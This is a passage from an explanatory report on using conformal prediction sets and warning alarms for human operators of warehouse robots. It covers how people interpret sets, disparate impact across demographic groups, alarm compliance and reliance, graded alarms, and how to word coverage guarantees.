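Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also choose α by how accurately people answer. A lower α produces larger sets, which are more likely to contain the right answer but harder to choose from. With 120 calibration images, there are 120 values of α to compare. Their search assumes that someone who finds the right answer in a set would also find it in any smaller set that still contained it, and that someone who overlooks it would also overlook it in a larger set. One response at a middle value then shows whether the same person would have answered correctly at half or more of the remaining values, so the search needs far fewer responses.

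A warehouse team should adopt only part of this method. The search optimizes accuracy, which counts a missed person and a mislabelled cart as equal errors. An operator limited to {pallet, cart} also can't report a person she sees on the screen. The team could restrict her choice among harmless labels but should always let her choose "person" or "stop".

### One case and an average

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to predict how much a prediction set will help an operator. If she has a calibrated probability, knows how bad each outcome would be and has no information that the model lacks, there is one best rule for deciding. A prediction set comes with no such rule, because it doesn't indicate which of its labels is more likely. Its coverage is also an average over many cases and calibration sets, while the operator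 faces a single case.

Even specialists confuse the two. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets the set {B, D} at 95 per cent confidence to mean that a patient's disease is B or D with 95 per cent probability. In the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues introduced the set with "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". That is fair for a comment nobody has looked at yet, but it may be wrong once the set is on the screen. In the earlier example with 1,000 test images and 90 per cent coverage, single-label sets were right 87.5 per cent of the time and larger sets were always right, so showing "90%" next to every set would have been wrong for both kinds.

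The mistake matters most for small sets. Standard methods are most likely to fail where a classifier is overconfident in a wrong answer, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025). So if the robot confidently mistakes a person lying on the floor for a pallet, the operator may see the set {pallet}. Single-label sets also helped people most in the online tasks, so she has probably learned to accept them.

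People also use sets in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39 per cent of participants given sets said they looked at the set first and then judged its labels, while about 23 per cent formed their own view first and then checked it against the set. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out. These researchers turn such habits into formal strategies, which can lead to very different decisions.

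Suppose an operator knows that, of every 100 objects, 90 are pallets, 9 are carts and 1 is a person. She sees the set {pallet, person} and knows that coverage is 95 per cent.

| What she does with the set | Her probability that it is a person |
|---|---|
| Uses it to check what she already expected | 1% |
| Treats its labels as equally likely | 50% |
| Prepares for the worst label in it | Not needed: she acts as if it is a person |

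In the first row, she divides the 95 per cent between pallet and person in the ratio 90 to 1, which gives a person a probability of about 1 per cent. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile only when that probability is above about 2 per cent, so she drives on. With either of the other strategies, she stops.

The team can make these readings more consistent by showing, next to each set, how often each of its labels was correct in the past. If 30 of the last 1,000 objects with the set {pallet, person} were people, the screen can show that figure. Three labels allow only seven non-empty sets, so the common ones would soon have large enough counts. With hundreds of labels, most sets would never occur twice, and Hullman and colleagues warn that such estimates become unreliable as the number of labels grows.

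### The case for sets

Supporters of prediction sets can point to controlled trials in which people did better with them, whatever strategy they used. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) accepts that evidence but still describes a gap between progress on methods and their practical impact. It attributes the gap to predictions almost never being the end goal, and argues for controlling how prediction errors affect decisions. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that people may not make ideal use of calibrated probabilities either.

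The worst-case rule of Kiyani and colleagues gives prediction sets a clearer purpose, and Hullman and colleagues consider its caution reasonable in some medical decisions. A robot operator could follow it easily, because "if the set includes a person, stop" takes no arithmetic, but the robot can apply a rule that simple faster and without her. Her time is better spent on cases where she can see or find out information the model doesn't have.

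That extra knowledge is the strongest reason to have a person in the loop, but it also complicates the guarantee. An operator who has heard that a maintenance crew is in aisle 4 should expect more people there than the model predicts. Neither the model's probabilities nor its coverage guarantee accounts for the crew. Hullman and colleagues point out that even calibrated probabilities can lead to worse decisions in such cases if the operator trusts them over what she knows.

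The operator's decision may also change the outcome being predicted. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) notes that the usual argument for prediction sets assumes the outcome doesn't depend on the action. That assumption holds for whether an object is a person, but it may not hold for where a worker will step next, because the worker may walk differently if the robot stops.

### Who gains from a set

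An average gain in accuracy can hide a loss for some people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a second round of trials, with 600 new online participants. Participants identified a person's occupation from a photograph or short biography, or the emotion in a recorded voice. Prediction sets again improved accuracy in most cases, but the benefit varied with the age or gender of the person shown, described or recorded.

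In the photograph task, ordinary prediction sets raised the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help, by 34 per cent for younger people and 8 per cent for older people. Cresswell and colleagues then calibrated the sets separately for each age group, which many researchers regard as the fair solution. This reduced the gap in coverage between groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points but increased the gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. With these sets, the odds of a correct answer were 37 per cent higher than without help for younger people and 9 per cent lower for older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

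The next table compares the groups that gained most and least. A ratio of 1 means that sets improved the odds equally for every group.

| Task | Ordinary sets | Sets calibrated by group |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Groups that are harder for the model to predict need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and people make worse choices from larger sets. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal set sizes across groups rather than equal coverage.

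This and the advice to give persons their own threshold may seem to conflict, but they apply to different situations. If a robot stops by itself whenever "person" is in the set, a larger set protects the person but delays the robot. If an operator has to pick one label, a larger set may make her choice worse. Equalising set sizes would lower coverage for the people the model recognises least reliably, so it would be the wrong remedy for a robot among people. The team would do better to keep coverage high for these people and reduce how much depends on the operator's choice.

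### From online labelling to robots

The experiments by Cresswell, Zhang, Straitouri and their colleagues had 4,551 participants. About five in six labelled images, and none controlled a robot. Zhang and colleagues' participants spent about 75 seconds on each image, long enough for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second to travel more than 100 metres. In both sets of trials by Cresswell and colleagues, participants had unlimited time and saw the correct answer after each choice. A robot operator may have two seconds to respond, and may never find out that she wrongly dismissed a warning.

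The tasks also counted every mistake equally. Hullman and colleagues argue that accuracy after the fact is a poor measure of decision quality because it ignores that some errors do more harm than others, and because a sensible decision can still turn out badly. An operator who stops for ten pallets to avoid hitting one person may have excellent judgement despite poor accuracy.

The results probably transfer best to a remote helper who answers questions while the robot stands still, because she chooses from a short list without an immediate deadline, much as the participants did. Even then, a person can answer a simple question wrongly, as in the Austin school-bus case. Research on alarms is more relevant to an operator who has to react to a moving robot.

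### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work while it is silent. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested how misses and false alarms affect each response, using 32 students who did a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system with an automated aid. An aid that tended to miss problems mainly affected reliance, while one that tended to give false alarms affected both and hurt overall performance more.

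This changes the calculation for α. The cost formula treats a false alarm as a fixed loss of time, but false alarms can also cause misses if operators stop responding. If the operator acts on a share c of correct warnings, the share of people that the robot and operator miss together is

α + (1 − α)(1 − c).

Suppose α, the share of people the system fails to warn about, is 5 per cent, and the operator acts on 95 per cent of warnings. The system and operator together miss 9.8 per cent of people. If lowering α to 1 per cent triples the false alarms and the operator then acts on only 80 per cent of warnings, they miss 20.8 per cent. These response rates are invented, but a team can measure its own. Until it does, it doesn't know whether lowering α protects more people.

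Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* that most people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. If a hazard is so rare that there are 105 false alarms for each correct one, a driver who did this would respond to about 1 per cent of alarms, and so to about 1 per cent of the hazards the system detects. Real drivers can check the road, so they would probably do better, but a system with a 5 per cent miss rate could still prevent very little.

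People may match probabilities with prediction sets too, choosing from the set about as often as it is said to contain the right answer. In the first trials by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose an answer from the set 95, 92 and 99 per cent of the time in the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94, 92 and 98 per cent. The researchers suggest that the varying size of the sets helped people see when to trust them, but probability matching would produce the same figures. If people couldn't tell which sets were wrong, they would have done better to choose from the set every time.

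### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely the danger is instead of being only on or off. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alarms that used colour or synthetic speech with people doing a tracking task. They found that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

The warehouse team can build a graded alarm from two thresholds for "person". The light turns red if "person" is in the set at α = 10 per cent, and amber if it is in the set only at α = 1 per cent. The invented false alarm rates used to choose α were 2 per cent at α = 10 per cent and 12 per cent at α = 1 per cent. At those rates, 10,000 encounters that include 100 people would look like this:

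| Light | People | Other objects | Share of lights that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Amber | 9 | 990 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 8,712 | n/a |

A single alarm at α = 1 per cent would be correct 7.7 per cent of the time. The graded version misses no more people, and operators should take its red light much more seriously. But its amber light would give 110 false alarms for each person it detected. Operators would soon learn to ignore it, so the robot should slow down on amber without involving the operator.

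### Showing uncertainty to drivers

A display can also show declining confidence before any alarm sounds. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and some drivers saw a display of how well it could cope. Those drivers took control faster when they had to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than the other drivers did.

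The display made takeovers faster, but a company that judged it only by how much drivers trusted the car might have rejected it. The experiment also resembles robot supervision much more closely than labelling photographs does, because the driver had another task and had to act in time.

A warehouse robot could base a similar display on the size of its prediction regions. If the disc around a worker's predicted position grew from 0.4 to 1.2 metres, the operator would see that the forecast was getting worse before the robot had to stop. But the drivers saw an estimate of the car's ability, not a conformal prediction region, so the team would have to test whether operators understand the growing disc, which some might mistake for the area where the worker is certain to stay.

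### Wording a guarantee

"95% safe" is a poor description of any of these systems. Suppose a robot misses the permitted 5 per cent of people, gives a false alarm in 4 per cent of encounters that don't involve a person, and meets a person in one encounter in 100. In 10,000 encounters, it warns of 95 of the 100 people and gives 396 false alarms. Only 19 per cent of its warnings are correct, and about one in 1,900 encounters without a warning involves a person. An operator could wrongly take "95% safe" to mean that 95 per cent of warnings are correct, that 95 per cent of trips end without a collision, or that the aisle in front of her is 95 per cent certain to be clear.

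A notice for a robot calibrated at a stricter level might read:

> In the lit aisles of this building, the robot warns in at least 99 of every 100 encounters with a standing or walking person, on average. This figure is based on 299 recorded encounters with the current camera. The figure does not cover people on the floor, people hidden by shelves, or the loading bay. Silence does not mean that the aisle is clear. If the robot warns, keep out of its path until it stops. If you see someone in its path, press stop, even if there is no warning.

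The 299 encounters are needed for 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 per cent. Each part of the notice is meant to prevent a particular mistake.

| Part of the notice | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|
| "encounters with a standing or walking person" | Thinking that 99 per cent of warnings are correct, or that 99 per cent of trips are safe |
| "of every 100 … on average" | Applying the figure to the encounter happening now |
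| "lit aisles of this building", "present camera" | Relying on it elsewhere or after a change of equipment |
| "does not cover people on the floor" | Assuming that unusual cases are included in the 1 in 100 |
| "Silence does not mean that the aisle is clear" | Treating a quiet robot as proof that nobody is there |
| "press stop, even if there is no warning" | Waiting for the robot to react first |

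The words "on average" don't tell workers enough about their own risk. A worker whose clothing makes her hard for the camera to detect may be missed far more often than once in 100 encounters, and she most needs to know this. The team should let workers test whether the robot detects them in their usual clothes. It should also test the notice by asking operators what they would do in a few specific situations. If several say they would step in front of a silent robot, the wording is inadequate, even if it is accurate.

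### Seconds, shifts and certificates

The notice has about 90 words. At four words a second, reading it takes more than 20 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers over 30 metres in that time. The notice belongs in training and at the entrance to the aisle. During an encounter, the operator needs a signal she can't mistake for another, the direction of the hazard and one action to take. A coverage figure on the screen would only give her more to read.

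A fleet manager has more time and must decide whether the robots should keep running. She needs the number of people missed and the number of false alarms per shift, separately for each building and before and after each software update. She also needs to know what share of warnings operators ignored. If that share rises, the false alarm rate may be too high even if coverage is on target.

For a certifier to check the claim, the documents must state the permitted error rate, the number of independent calibration examples, the confidence level and the excluded conditions. If the safety case relies on an operator responding to warnings, it also needs evidence that operators do respond. As in the joint test of a robot and its helpers, 59 independent trials without a failure would support a response rate of at least 95 per cent, but warnings should be as rare in the trials as they are in the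 warehouse.
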